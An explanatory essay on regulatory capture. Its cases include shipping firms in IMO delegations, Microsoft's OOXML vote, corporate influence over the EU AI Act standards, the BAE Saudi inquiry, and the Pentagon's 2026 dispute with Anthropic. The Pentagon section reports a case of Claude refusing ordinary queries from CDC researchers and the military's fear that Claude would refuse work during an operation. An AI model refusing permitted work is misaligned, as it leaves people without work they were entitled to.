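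### Shipping companies inside national delegations

The International Maritime Organization (IMO) is the UN agency that sets safety and environmental rules for ships. Its member governments choose their own delegates, who may be company employees. These employees can speak in the state's name, which gives their company more influence than a sympathetic state would.

DeSmog's *UN Shipping Climate Talks ‘Captured’ by Industry* describes a 2017 study of the IMO's environmental committee by InfluenceMap, a think tank that studies corporate influence on climate policy. InfluenceMap found that 31 of 100 member states had brought business representatives to the committee's latest meeting at the time. Some countries pay a private company to run their ship registry, which enrols ships under the country's flag. The flag determines whose rules a ship must follow. Commercial registries led five of the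 national delegations.

Transparency International, an anti-corruption group, named some of the delegates to the committee's July 2017 meeting. According to Bunker Index (2018), Brazil's delegation included five advisers from Vale, a mining company with large shipping interests. The Marshall Islands sent 12 representatives, eight of whom worked for International Registries, the private company that runs the country's ship registry.

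The 2017 figures show that companies had access, but not who decided each country's position. InfluenceMap's total counts a state with one company engineer on a technical working group the same as a state with a delegation led by a registry. Brazil also had its own reason to oppose expensive climate rules, because its iron ore has to travel much further to China than Australia's. The industry was divided too, and InfluenceMap's *Corporate Capture of the IMO* notes that Maersk, the market leader, and Sweden's Stena Line appeared to favour ambitious climate action.

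The Marshall Islands is better evidence of a conflict between a state and the company using its seat. The country earns money from the registry, but rising seas could make its low-lying islands uninhabitable. When Tony de Brum, its former foreign minister, tried to take the country's seat, registry representatives resisted. The government later became one of the strongest supporters of a charge on shipping emissions, so the registry's influence over the delegation wasn't permanent.

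Transparency International found that five countries, including the Marshall Islands and Panama, registered 52 per cent of the world's commercial fleet and supplied 43.5 per cent of the International Maritime Organization's (IMO) funding from member states. Each country has one vote, but many IMO treaties take effect only after countries with a large share of the world's shipping ratify them, so countries with large registries can have more power than their one vote gives them. The group also found that company employees in delegations were not subject to conflict-of-interest rules or a code of conduct.

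The IMO's secretary-general, Kitack Lim, replied in 2017 that governments alone decide who represents them, as in other technical UN agencies. He added that 77 non-governmental organisations had consultative status, according to Ships & Ports. Lim described the rules fairly, but these observers can't vote, and Transparency International found that they risked expulsion for criticising the agency or reporting what countries said.

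Companies that wanted no climate target got their way only until 2018, when the IMO's members agreed to at least halve shipping emissions by 2050. In 2023 members raised the target to net zero by about 2050. The most visible setback since then came in October 2025, when members postponed a vote on emissions pricing by a year after the United States government openly threatened supporters with tariffs, visa restrictions and port fees.

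### Microsoft and the vote on OOXML

Companies can also gain influence through the national bodies that vote on technical standards. Many of these bodies are private associations, but they cast their country's vote. Companies can join them, usually for a fee.

In 2007 Microsoft wanted the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) to approve Office Open XML (OOXML), the file format used by Word, Excel and PowerPoint. ISO had already approved a rival, OpenDocument, which IBM and Sun Microsystems supported. Some governments were beginning to require standard formats, so Microsoft risked losing government customers if ISO did not approve OOXML.

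Approval required two thirds of the votes cast by full members of the responsible committee, and no more than a quarter of all national votes could be against. In the ballot that closed in September 2007, 17 of 32 full members voted in favour, or 53 per cent. Of the 69 countries that voted yes or no, 18 voted against, or 26 per cent. Microsoft therefore needed five more yes votes from full members and one fewer no vote overall. Countries could change their votes after discussing the technical objections. By the end of March 2008, 24 of 32 full members were in favour and 14 per cent of all votes were against, so OOXML passed.

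Sweden's vote on OOXML shows how a company could influence a national vote. More than 20 companies, many of them Microsoft partners, joined the Swedish committee shortly before it voted in favour. A Microsoft employee had offered partners marketing support for joining and voting yes. Microsoft said that the employee had acted against company policy and that it had withdrawn the offer. The Swedish standards body cancelled the result because one participant had voted more than once, and Sweden abstained. About ten countries upgraded to full membership shortly before the 2007 deadline, and most of them voted for OOXML.

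IBM also lobbied national committees, against Microsoft. Many countries had technical reasons for changing their votes after Microsoft's supporters agreed to amend the text, and nobody has shown that packed committees decided the final result. Microsoft got the standard it wanted, while the national bodies gained little beyond some membership fees. The public got a published description of the format that most offices already used, but two competing standards made it harder for governments to use standards to reduce their dependence on Microsoft.

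### Who writes the standards for the EU's AI Act

In May 2023 the European Commission asked two European standards organisations, CEN and CENELEC, to write standards for the AI Act. The standards cover high-risk AI systems, so they affect frontier AI developers mainly when someone uses their models in a high-risk product. Experts draft the standards in working groups of the two organisations' joint AI committee, JTC 21, and national delegations vote on them.

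JTC 21 doesn't publish a list of its members. Corporate Europe Observatory's *Bias baked in* (2025) therefore searched LinkedIn and other websites for people who said they took part, or whom others described as members. It found 143:

| Employer | People | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Companies | 54 | 38% |
| Consultancies | 24 | 17% |
| Academia and think tanks | 23 | 16% |
| Civil society | 13 | 9% |
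| Others | 29 | 20% |

Corporate Europe Observatory combines the first two groups and concludes that companies and consultancies make up 55 per cent. But the people it found may not be typical, since consultants, for instance, have a commercial reason to advertise their membership. It is also unclear how much of the committee the count covers. The Commission told Corporate Europe Observatory that more than 200 experts were involved, ITU's *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025) gives more than 300, and *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) gives over 1,000 contributors, including people in national bodies.

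In a questionnaire that JTC 21's own task group on inclusiveness started in March 2025, civil society, public authorities, academics and independents made up more than half of the experts, according to the European Commission. Companies had a majority in Corporate Europe Observatory's count, and the two results may differ mainly in how they treat consultants. If the 24 consultants in the Observatory's count had called themselves independent, companies would have made up only 38 per cent of its sample. A consultant may be independent or may be working for a technology company, and JTC 21 doesn't require consultants to name their clients publicly.

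Headcounts also don't show how much work each person does. *Mapping the Regulatory Learning Space for the EU AI Act* (2025) finds that most participation comes from large multinationals that can afford teams of experts, while charities, small firms and academics struggle to keep up. An official in one national committee told Corporate Europe Observatory that about twenty people there followed the work and at most five wrote the standards.

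A multinational can also join the national bodies of several countries. Microsoft employees regularly led at least three national delegations, including Ireland's. One expert recalled realising, after people from seven countries had supported the same view, that "they all have the same line manager". The committee's online platform lists the national body that appointed each expert but not the expert's employer, which makes shared employers hard to notice. Delegation leaders must present their national committee's agreed position rather than their employer's, but a Microsoft employee who leads a delegation may have helped to shape that position.

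The national bodies gain skilled staff whose employers pay for their time, which is another bureaucratic subsidy. Ireland's standards body and Microsoft, for example, co-hosted a plenary meeting of JTC 21 at the company's Dublin office in February 2024. Ireland also has an interest in good relations with Microsoft, a large employer there.

Having company engineers on the committee makes sense because few people outside companies have built and tested large AI systems. The Commission also argues that the conflict-of-interest rules for its own expert groups would exclude anyone working for an AI provider. That is a reason to let engineers take part, but not a reason to withhold their employers' names from the public.

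Companies don't control every important position. Small Business Standards, which represents small firms and receives EU funding, leads the working group on risk management and quality management. Consumer, trade union and environmental groups also receive EU money to take part in standard-setting, though they can't vote. But *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) finds that academics and civil society have a limited role in practice, often because they lack money or don't know they can participate.

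The clearest test of company influence so far was a dispute over quality management, the procedures a developer uses to check that its systems comply with the law. An expert interviewed by Corporate Europe Observatory said that large American technology companies pushed JTC 21 to use ISO/IEC 42001, an existing international standard. A Microsoft employee had edited that standard and was also JTC 21's editor for the European version. In the international standard, risk mainly means risk to the organisation, whereas the AI Act covers risks to people's health, safety and rights. A company using the international definition could therefore have weighed harm to people against its own profits.

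The companies that wanted ISO/IEC 42001 accepted as a substitute lost this dispute. The Commission judged the standard unsuitable, and JTC 21 went through it line by line, keeping what fitted the Act. The resulting standard, EN 18286, may include some of the wording the companies wanted. Arthur Cox's *Horizon Scanner* (2026) reported on 2 December that EN 18286 was the first AI Act standard the Commission had cited in the EU's Official Journal.

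The argument over ISO/IEC 42001 delayed work on quality management by more than a year. Some people told Corporate Europe Observatory that large companies may have wanted the delay, but offered no direct proof. Late standards were the main justification for postponing the high-risk rules through the Digital Omnibus. Companies that wanted more time therefore benefited from the dispute even though they lost it, whether or not anyone planned the delay.

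The Commission can also reject a finished standard, as its treatment of ISO/IEC 42001 shows, and it reviewed all the drafts in February 2025. Seven of its officials follow the committee as observers. But outsiders still can't check whose employees supported which wording. After a complaint by Corporate Europe Observatory, the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, opened an inquiry in September 2025. In an April 2026 letter, she said the lack of public access to the committee's membership, agendas and minutes was still a problem (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*, 2026). On 27 November she asked the Commission to make the process more transparent (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026).

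## When the state is a company's customer, investor or promoter

Most of the governments that lent companies a seat stood to gain jobs, fees or exports. A government has a more direct interest when it buys a company's product, owns its shares or relies on its service, because a rule that costs the company money may also leave the government worse off.

Suppose country A's treasury owns 20 per cent of the heater company, and A's safety authority proposes a rule that would cost the company 100 a year and bring households benefits worth 150. The country as a whole would gain 50. But the treasury would bear 20 of the company's loss, while the fires that the rule prevents don't appear in its accounts. A treasury that looks only at its own budget will oppose the rule, and it can do so in private meetings with other ministries. It would have the same reason to oppose the rule if it took a share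 of the company's revenue instead.

A defence ministry that buys heaters for its barracks may oppose the rule because it expects higher prices. If only one company can supply them, the ministry will also worry about that company's survival. Even if the state owns no part of a company, ministers may protect it as a "national champion" because they want their country to have a strong firm in that industry. France treated Mistral in this way.

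A government that buys from, invests in or promotes a company needs little persuading to act for it. But the company can also depend on the government, since a company that sells to the state can lose those sales by displeasing it.

### BAE Systems and the Saudi inquiry

BAE Systems, Britain's largest arms company, supplied military aircraft to Saudi Arabia under contracts known as Al-Yamamah. British officials considered the programme central to relations with Saudi Arabia and hoped the country would next buy the Typhoon fighter. In July 2004 the Serious Fraud Office (SFO), an independent prosecutor, began investigating allegations that BAE had paid bribes in connection with Al-Yamamah. The table follows the High Court's account in *Corner House Research & Campaign Against Arms Trade* (2008).

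| Date | Who acted | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| November 2005 | BAE | Asked the attorney general to stop the investigation |
| December 2005 | The cabinet secretary, Britain's top civil servant | Warned of damage to the Typhoon sale, counter-terrorism and Middle East policy |
| January 2006 | The attorney general and the SFO's director | Decided to continue |
| From July 2006 | Saudi representatives | Threatened to drop the Typhoon purchase and end close cooperation on intelligence and diplomacy |
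| 8 December 2006 | Tony Blair, the prime minister | Urged the attorney general to reconsider |
| 14 December 2006 | Robert Wardle, the SFO's director | Announced the end of the investigation |

BAE made its request after the SFO ordered it to disclose payments to agents. In a memorandum marked strictly confidential, its solicitors wrote that the investigation would damage relations with Saudi Arabia and "almost inevitably" lose Britain its largest export contract in a decade. BAE's legal director said he had already discussed this with the most senior official at the Ministry of Defence. The attorney general's office replied that it couldn't properly accept a strictly confidential submission, and the arguments went to the SFO instead.

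Britain had joined a convention against bribing foreign officials, drawn up by the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries. Article 5 forbids letting national economic interest or the possible effect on relations with another state influence an investigation. The SFO's case controller, Matthew Cowie, quoted the article to BAE's solicitors. The cabinet secretary still raised both considerations in reply, along with security.

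The Saudi threat came as the SFO was about to obtain records of Swiss bank accounts. The campaign groups that later challenged Wardle's decision in court cited a newspaper report that Prince Bandar bin Sultan had delivered the threat to Blair's chief of staff. The government told the court to proceed on that basis, but Bandar had no chance to give his account.

Even then, the attorney general, Lord Goldsmith, said in October that it wouldn't be right to stop a well-founded case because of the threat. Helen Garlick, an assistant director at the SFO, wrote that the government's arguments were the same as a year earlier. But the British ambassador to Saudi Arabia met Wardle three times and told him that "British lives on British streets were at risk". Blair based his appeal on national security but said the Typhoon negotiations were also a concern. Wardle and Goldsmith had been considering whether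 BAE might plead guilty to limited charges, but it was said at a meeting between Blair and Goldsmith that this was unlikely to reduce the offence to the Saudi royal family.

When Wardle ended the investigation, the SFO said it had given no weight to commercial interests. He later testified that the danger to lives had left him no choice, and that he would have ended the investigation even if he had thought doing so broke Article 5.

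### How much BAE caused

BAE asked for the outcome a year before it happened, but the judgment contains no evidence that BAE arranged the Saudi threat. Saudi officials had their own reasons to keep investigators away from the Swiss accounts. The January 2006 decision shows that BAE's request wasn't enough by itself, even with support from inside the British government. The main change after that was the explicit threat. Saudi Arabia pressed Britain and British ministers pressed their own prosecutor, so both governments acted as proxies.

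The threat to buy other aircraft was credible because Bandar had just spent a week in Paris negotiating for alternative fighters. The threat to end cooperation against terrorism was harder to assess. A senior British security official wrote that Saudi leaders had made counter-terrorism a top priority, so ending cooperation would have hurt them too. But they saw the United States as their main partner, which made Britain easier to do without.

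Wardle couldn't judge the danger himself, so he had to rely on a government that also wanted the aircraft sale. The judges acknowledged that they couldn't assess the risk either. The SFO's legal independence protected it less than it might seem to, because officials could change its decision by telling it what would happen if it continued the investigation.

In April 2008 the High Court ruled that Wardle had acted unlawfully by giving in to the threat. It reasoned that the threat would have been futile if somebody had explained that the law didn't allow it to succeed. This is a good argument about bargaining as well as law, because there is little point in threatening an authority that can't give in. However, it works only if the other side believes that the authority is really bound by the law, and a country that makes the threat may carry it out if it doesn't believe this.

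The House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed the ruling on 30 July. It held that Wardle had discretion to decide that protecting British lives outweighed pursuing the investigation, according to the New Law Journal's *Law Reports* (2008). The law lords nevertheless called the threat "ugly and obviously unwelcome", according to *Serious Fraud Office win appeal in the House of Lords* (2008), a statement by The Corner House and CAAT, the two groups that had brought the case.

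It remains uncertain whether this was capture. BAE maintained that Saudi Arabia had approved its payments, which would have made them lawful commissions, and Goldsmith doubted that the SFO could prove otherwise. The public may have been better off without the investigation if the danger to lives was real, but if officials exaggerated it, Britain gave up enforcing its bribery law partly to protect an arms sale. Saudi Arabia ordered 72 Typhoons in 2007. Garlick had warned that American authorities might take up the case, and in 2010 BAE pleaded guilty in the United States to a conspiracy that included false statements about its anti-bribery controls, and paid a $400 million fine.

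### Public money and AI companies

Governments now have several kinds of stake in AI companies. In July 2025 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, gave Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million, according to the *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) from the US District Court for the Northern District of California. Google, OpenAI and xAI received agreements with the same ceiling that summer. In January 2026 Pete Hegseth, who heads the department, ordered that all its AI contracts allow "any lawful use". This requirement limits the conditions that developers can impose on the military, but doesn't change the public rules that developers must follow. If the department opposed a safety bill because the bill might delay a model it had ordered, for example, that would be evidence that a contract had affected regulation.

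American export promotion is more explicitly linked to regulation. In July 2025 President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to create a programme to export American AI systems. Groups of companies propose packages of chips, models and applications, and the government can support those it chooses with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Trump also told the State Department to encourage partner countries to adopt rules that favour the use of American AI, and to analyse foreign regulations that make American products less competitive. Diplomats therefore have a reason to take up a developer's complaint without waiting for a request. To show that the programme has weakened foreign regulation, one would need to find a country that relaxed a rule to get a package, or did so after American officials raised the rule in negotiations.

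Developers also make agreements directly with foreign governments. Anthropic and OpenAI each signed a non-binding memorandum with Britain's technology department in 2025. OpenAI's covers the possible use of its models in public services, investment in infrastructure and sharing technical information with the government's AI Security Institute. The department was also responsible for preparing any British AI law. Officials who had promised ministers better services through OpenAI's models might hesitate to propose rules that OpenAI disliked, but they would also learn more about the models they might regulate. Comparing drafts of a bill from before and after the agreement would give better evidence of capture than the agreement itself.

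The US government also became a shareholder in chip makers. In August 2025 it agreed to buy almost 10 per cent of Intel for $8.9 billion, mostly with money that Intel had been due to receive as grants. The government took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters. Because it also sets tariffs and export controls on chips, some of its decisions can now raise or lower the value of its shares.

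Export controls on chips for China are the clearest case of a connection between public revenue and a particular rule. In April 2025 the US government stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip there without a licence. In July it announced that it would grant licences, and in August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give it 15 per cent of their revenue from these sales. In December Trump said that Nvidia could sell the more powerful H200 in China for a 25 per cent share. The government had decided to relax the control before the first payment agreement, so the money may not have caused that decision. But once the government takes a share of every sale, tightening the control again would reduce its income.

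### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

A government can use its position as a customer against a company, as happened to Anthropic in 2026. American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and the company had a top secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting. In autumn 2025 the Pentagon told Anthropic to remove all its restrictions on how the military could use Claude. Anthropic gave up most of them but refused to allow lethal autonomous warfare or mass surveillance of Americans. It argued that Claude wasn't reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing surveillance law didn't account for what AI makes possible. The restrictions were only written terms, which Anthropic couldn't enforce itself because it couldn't see what the military asked Claude or switch off a deployed model.

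On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise, he said, he would either declare the company a supply chain risk or use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. These threats implied that Claude was both too dangerous to use and essential to national security.

Anthropic refused. On 27 February Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced that companies doing business with the military could have no commercial dealings with Anthropic. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a risk under two laws. The next day Emil Michael, the Pentagon official negotiating with Anthropic, wrote in an email to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, that "we are very close here".

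Anthropic challenged each designation in a different court. In California, Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the government's measures in March, and on 27 August she ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The law in that case concerns the risk that an adversary will sabotage a system. Lin found no reason to believe Anthropic would sabotage one, and concluded that the government had unlawfully punished the company for its public criticism. She added that the Pentagon could choose any supplier it liked.

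The federal appeals court in Washington reached the opposite result on 25 September, by two votes to one. It was applying the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act, which the majority read as requiring no bad motive. The majority wrote that the question turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The law firm Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that it was enough for the Pentagon reasonably to fear that Claude would refuse to work during an operation. The dissenting judge thought this law required malicious intent too.

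The evidence of danger was weak. The majority relied partly on a case in which Claude had refused to answer researchers at another agency. According to Lin's ruling, that agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, had been using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic had worked to fix the problem. The majority also relied on a claim that Anthropic had objected to a possible military operation, but Lin treated it as undisputed that Amodei had told the Pentagon he had no objection. Still, Anthropic does train some restrictions into its models, so the Pentagon could reasonably worry about what a future version might refuse.

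On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Two days later, Michael said on television that Anthropic was still "definitely" a risk and that the Pentagon wasn't using Claude for war activities (Freedom Bunker, *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk*, 2026). The appeals court's decision lets the Pentagon keep Claude out of its own systems and its contractors' defence work, but doesn't bar Anthropic from other federal agencies.

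The Pentagon depended on Anthropic as well. After announcing the ban, it kept using Claude to support its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*, and other agencies sought access to Anthropic's newer Mythos model. But Hegseth could risk a confrontation because, as he told Anthropic, many other suppliers had never raised such concerns. Anthropic estimates that the exclusion cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Even a much smaller loss could make a developer that relied on military sales give in.

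The government wanted fewer restrictions than the company did, so this wasn't regulatory capture. The Pentagon could also appeal to the reasonable principle that elected governments, not their suppliers, should decide how the armed forces act within the law. Refusing to buy Claude would have satisfied that principle, but the Pentagon went much further and tried to stop military contractors from doing unrelated business with Anthropic.

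The dispute may still affect regulation. In a leaked memo to employees, Amodei said Anthropic's support for AI regulation was one reason the Pentagon disfavoured the company. The two courts disagreed on whether the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech. If other developers believe it did, they may hesitate to support safety rules that the administration opposes. A government could then shape what companies lobby for, and if those companies later agreed with it, that would be poor evidence that they had influenced it.

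### Whether regulation would lose a race with China

In October, 17 former national security officials supported Anthropic's request for a rehearing. They warned that excluding the company could limit the government's access to advanced AI while the United States competes with China, according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. Companies and politicians more often cite competition with China to argue against regulation.

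Whether a rule could end the United States' lead depends on what the rule slows down. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese developers. If the Americans must wait a month before releasing each finished model, their lead in released models falls to five months. It falls no further, because they can train the next model while they wait. The rule could also let the armed forces use each finished model immediately. If a rule instead slowed American research by 10 per cent, American developers would do only four and a half years' work in five years, and the lead would be gone if Chinese developers kept up their pace.

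The argument is therefore a real security reason against a rule when the rule slows research that matters for defence, Chinese developers face no comparable burden, and a narrower rule wouldn't solve the problem. It is weak against a duty to publish safety plans, like the one in Utah's bill, because that would take little of a large developer's time. Some rules could even protect the lead. For example, requiring developers to guard their models against theft costs them money but makes the models harder for a rival to copy. China also has its own AI rules. Since 2023, companies offering generative AI to the Chinese public have had to control its content, and many must undergo a security assessment, although these duties don't apply to research that stays inside a company.

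Knowing who first raised a security concern helps to show whether it is the government's own or a company's. If defence or intelligence agencies warned about a rule before any company complained, the concern is probably their own. Garlick made a similar point in the BAE case when she wrote that the SFO would have expected to hear of a danger to security at the start of its investigation.

Another way to test a defence argument against a rule is to propose exempting military work. Officials who are worried about defence should accept the rule with that exemption, whereas a company that mainly wants to avoid the cost of civilian rules will keep opposing it. The argument is especially doubtful when the rule has no plausible connection to defence, as with Minnesota's ban on making fake nude images.

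A government that believes it is in a close race should act on that belief even when doing so hurts its own companies. The US government's opposition to safety rules on the grounds that China might catch up is hard to reconcile with letting Nvidia sell advanced chips to China for a share of the revenue. Nvidia argues that these sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology. That may be true, but competition with China then becomes a reason both to regulate less at home and to sell more abroad, and American companies profit from both. Hegseth, however, acted against an American company when he banned Anthropic's Claude three days after praising its "exquisite capabilities". He apparently cared more about controlling how the military could use AI than about having every leading American model.

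## When AI companies ask for regulation: the charge of blocking competitors

Anthropic's support for AI regulation, which Amodei thought had counted against it at the Pentagon, has also drawn criticism from some politicians and investors, who say that leading AI developers ask for rules to keep smaller companies out of the market. If the critics are right, these developers want the government to restrict their rivals, unlike most of the companies in earlier cases, which wanted a government to hold back a regulator.

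### How a costly rule can be profitable

A rule can cost a company money and still be profitable if it costs competitors more. Suppose country B requires a yearly test that costs 500,000 for each model of heater. A large manufacturer that sells a million heaters of one model a year pays 0.50 per heater, while a small one that sells 10,000 pays 50. If the small manufacturers give up and the large one can then raise its price by 2, it earns an extra 2 million a year and spends 500,000 of that on the test. It therefore has good reason to lobby for the test even if the test never finds a fault.

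Now suppose the rule exempts manufacturers that sell fewer than 50,000 heaters. The large manufacturer still pays 500,000, but its small competitors pay nothing and stay in the market. The large manufacturer no longer has an obvious commercial reason to want the test, unless it expects a stricter rule otherwise or thinks buyers will prefer tested heaters.

Stigler had described industries that seek to control who can enter their markets. In 1983, the economist Bruce Yandle explained in *Bootleggers and Baptists* how such industries find allies. Yandle had joined a federal agency in 1976 to review the cost of proposed regulations, expecting to teach regulators some economics. He was surprised to find that some industry representatives feared he would succeed in getting rid of expensive rules.

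He named his theory after laws that closed bars on Sundays. Baptists supported these laws on moral grounds, while bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally, gained customers when the bars were shut. The Baptists gave politicians a respectable reason to pass a law that also suited the bootleggers, and neither group had to deceive anyone or even meet the other.

The bootleggers and Baptists theory explains why a law passes but not whether it is a good one, since closing bars might reduce drunkenness even if bootleggers profit. Yandle's *Bootleggers and Baptists in Retrospect* (1999) called his theory "perhaps novel but crude". *Bootleggers & Baptists* (2018), by another former regulator, found such coalitions under several American administrations, although the moral arguments that succeeded varied greatly from one to another. Opponents of regulation can have Baptists too. An investor who would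 profit from fewer AI rules may find allies who sincerely care about free speech or fear losing a race with China.

The R Street Institute, an American think tank that favours free markets, applies the theory to AI. It casts campaigners against AI risks, many of them sincere, as the Baptists and established developers as the bootleggers. It argues that developers want protection because competition is strong. Quality-adjusted prices for generative AI models have fallen by about 80 per cent since 2023, and the technical lead has passed between five or six companies. The motive is plausible, but the institute doesn't identify an AI law that has kept a competitor out.

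### Altman's licence and Sacks's accusation

In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told a Senate subcommittee that a new federal agency should license the development of AI models above a certain level of capability, with the power to withdraw the licence from a developer that broke its safety standards. He added that the rules shouldn't hold back smaller companies or open-source projects. According to Leach (2026), in *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, this was the first of six hearings on AI oversight, and their 21 witnesses overwhelmingly represented the technology industry.

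A licence requirement can exclude competitors more effectively than a duty to publish or report, because a company can't operate until it gets permission. New trunk airlines faced this barrier under the Civil Aeronautics Board. Altman's exception for small projects wouldn't have removed the danger of excluding competitors, since a start-up would have needed a licence just when its models became good enough to compete with OpenAI's.

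If OpenAI had mainly wanted a barrier, however, it should have wanted one even more by 2025, when it faced stronger competition. Instead, Altman told the Senate in May 2025 that requiring government approval before releasing models would be disastrous. He may have changed his mind about the best policy or adapted to a new administration. OpenAI's private lobbying was also less favourable to regulation than his 2023 testimony. It had already asked EU officials not to classify its general-purpose models as high-risk under the AI Act. Wei and colleagues note that many companies support AI regulation much less in private than in public.

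The best-known accusation came from David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, who wrote on X in October 2025 that Anthropic was running "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He also blamed the company for a wave of state regulation that he said was damaging start-ups.

Amodei replied that the California law Anthropic had supported exempted companies with less than $500 million in annual revenue. He also said that harming start-ups would make no sense for Anthropic, because tens of thousands of them were its customers, and that he would prefer a single federal standard. His point about the exemption is stronger than his point about customers, which is only partly convincing because a start-up that trains its own frontier model is a competitor.

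### Who pays under the laws and promises

The table compares Altman's licence with the measures that OpenAI or Anthropic supported up to late 2026.

| Measure | Who bears the cost | Who is exempt | Effect on new competitors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licensing proposal, 2023 | Developers above a level of capability still to be set | Smaller projects | Could keep them out once they become serious rivals |
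| California and Illinois frontier laws | Mainly developers with over $500 million in revenue | Smaller companies, from the main duties | Little direct cost until they grow large |
| "Pacing the Frontier" letter | Nobody, unless a law or agreement follows | Everyone | None by itself |
| Amodei's call for coordination on pace | Developers that agree to slow down | Developers outside the agreement | Depends on whether it binds them |
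| White House accord | The six companies that signed | Everyone else | None directly |

California's law, which the governor signed in September 2025, covers developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. All of them must publish some information about new models and report serious safety incidents. Only those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish and follow a plan for managing catastrophic risks. Amodei's reply to Sacks was slightly too broad, because a developer with little revenue but a very large model still has some duties. Illinois later passed a frontier AI law with the same revenue threshold, again with support from within the industry.

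Among rivals, other large developers are the most likely to bear an unwelcome cost under these laws. A former congressional staffer told Wei and colleagues that large companies may want to write their existing practices into law, which would spare them new compliance costs while forcing competitors "to be operating at that level". For instance, Anthropic already published a safety plan, so a law requiring one cost it less than it cost a developer without one. Anthropic may gain from this, but the public may too if the plan reduces risks. The law also leaves new companies free to enter the market.

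Developers' response to an earlier California bill is also evidence against the idea that they generally want regulation to keep competitors out. In 2024 the legislature passed SB 1047, which would have required the largest companies to document and review a narrow class of advanced models. According to the AI Now Institute's *Recasting regulation as a barrier to innovation*, much of the technology industry fought even this limited bill as hard as it could. The governor vetoed it. If established developers had thought that safety rules would protect them from start-ups, more of them would probably have welcomed the bill. But they may have expected its duties to burden them more than the protection would help, and some of them supported the milder law a year later.

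The White House accord imposes no legal duties. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed it with Trump on 29 September 2026 and, as the Associated Press reported, promised to police themselves. They agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board oversight committee. These arrangements would be relatively expensive for a small company, but no small company has to adopt them. That would change if, for example, federal agencies bought AI only from companies that had signed. OpenAI and Anthropic's support for the "Pacing the Frontier" letter commits other companies to even less, since a letter has no legal force.

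### Where to set the threshold

*The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) explains that thresholds focus regulation on the companies that most need scrutiny, but that most risks rise gradually and don't begin at a particular number. Legislators therefore use a measurable substitute for danger. For example, the EU's AI Act uses 10²⁵ computing operations, and President Biden's executive order on AI used 10²⁶.

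*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) argues that simple thresholds of this kind are easier to administer and more predictable for companies, but that governments must be able to change them. It cites the computing power used in pre-training, the first and longest stage of training a language model, as a measure that went wrong. A fixed computing threshold can also come to cover smaller companies as computing gets cheaper. If the cost of computing halves every two years, a training run that costs 100 million today will cost 25 million in four years, and many more companies will be able to afford it.

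A revenue threshold avoids this problem but creates the opposite one. A company with billions from investors and no product could train a very dangerous model and escape the main duties because it has no revenue. This gap weakens the safety rules, but it favours new competitors over established ones.

Some proposals would restrict entry much more. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) favours a computing threshold that rises over time, so that it covers only the few companies able to train frontier models. But it also suggests selling the latest AI chips only to companies that join the regulatory scheme, and letting only supervised developers train potentially risky frontier models. An agency with these powers could keep out a new company by delaying its application. This would be harder if the agency had to decide by a deadline and admit every applicant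 that met published standards.

The idea of government approval has also returned in Washington. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* describes how the administration pressed Republican legislators in Nebraska and Tennessee to weaken or abandon AI safety bills, then considered reviving government review of powerful models before release. Officials were discussing a working group of technology executives and government officials to examine possible procedures. If executives of the leading companies helped design a compulsory review, they could ask for one that their own staff could handle easily and a small company couldn't, or for one so weak that it delayed nobody.

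### What European privacy law did to competition

Regulation can strengthen large companies even if they never asked for it. The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which limits how organisations may use personal data, has applied since 25 May 2018. In *Privacy & market concentration*, Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg (2022) studied its effect on vendors, the outside companies that supply websites with services such as advertising, hosting and audience measurement. During 2018 they repeatedly visited more than 27,000 popular websites through a connection that made them appear to be in France, and recorded which vendors each site used.

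A week after enforcement began, the number of links between websites and vendors had fallen by 15 per cent. Websites were more likely to keep their largest vendors, so market concentration rose by 17 per cent. Google and Facebook gained most. By the end of 2018, the number of links and overall concentration had returned to their earlier levels. Concentration among advertising vendors, however, rose by 25.3 per cent at first and was still 6.3 per cent higher at the end of the year. The journal version, *Privacy and Market Concentration*, notes that regulators had scrutinised advertising vendors most closely.

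Johnson and colleagues are more confident about the changes in the first week than the later ones, because websites had been adding vendors for years and they had no good comparison group without the GDPR. They also didn't observe prices, so they can't say whether websites paid more. *Before and after GDPR* (2021), a study of mobile apps, found no sign that the law had changed the distribution of companies that track users. It suggests that some small tracking companies may even benefit because regulators and the public watch them less closely.

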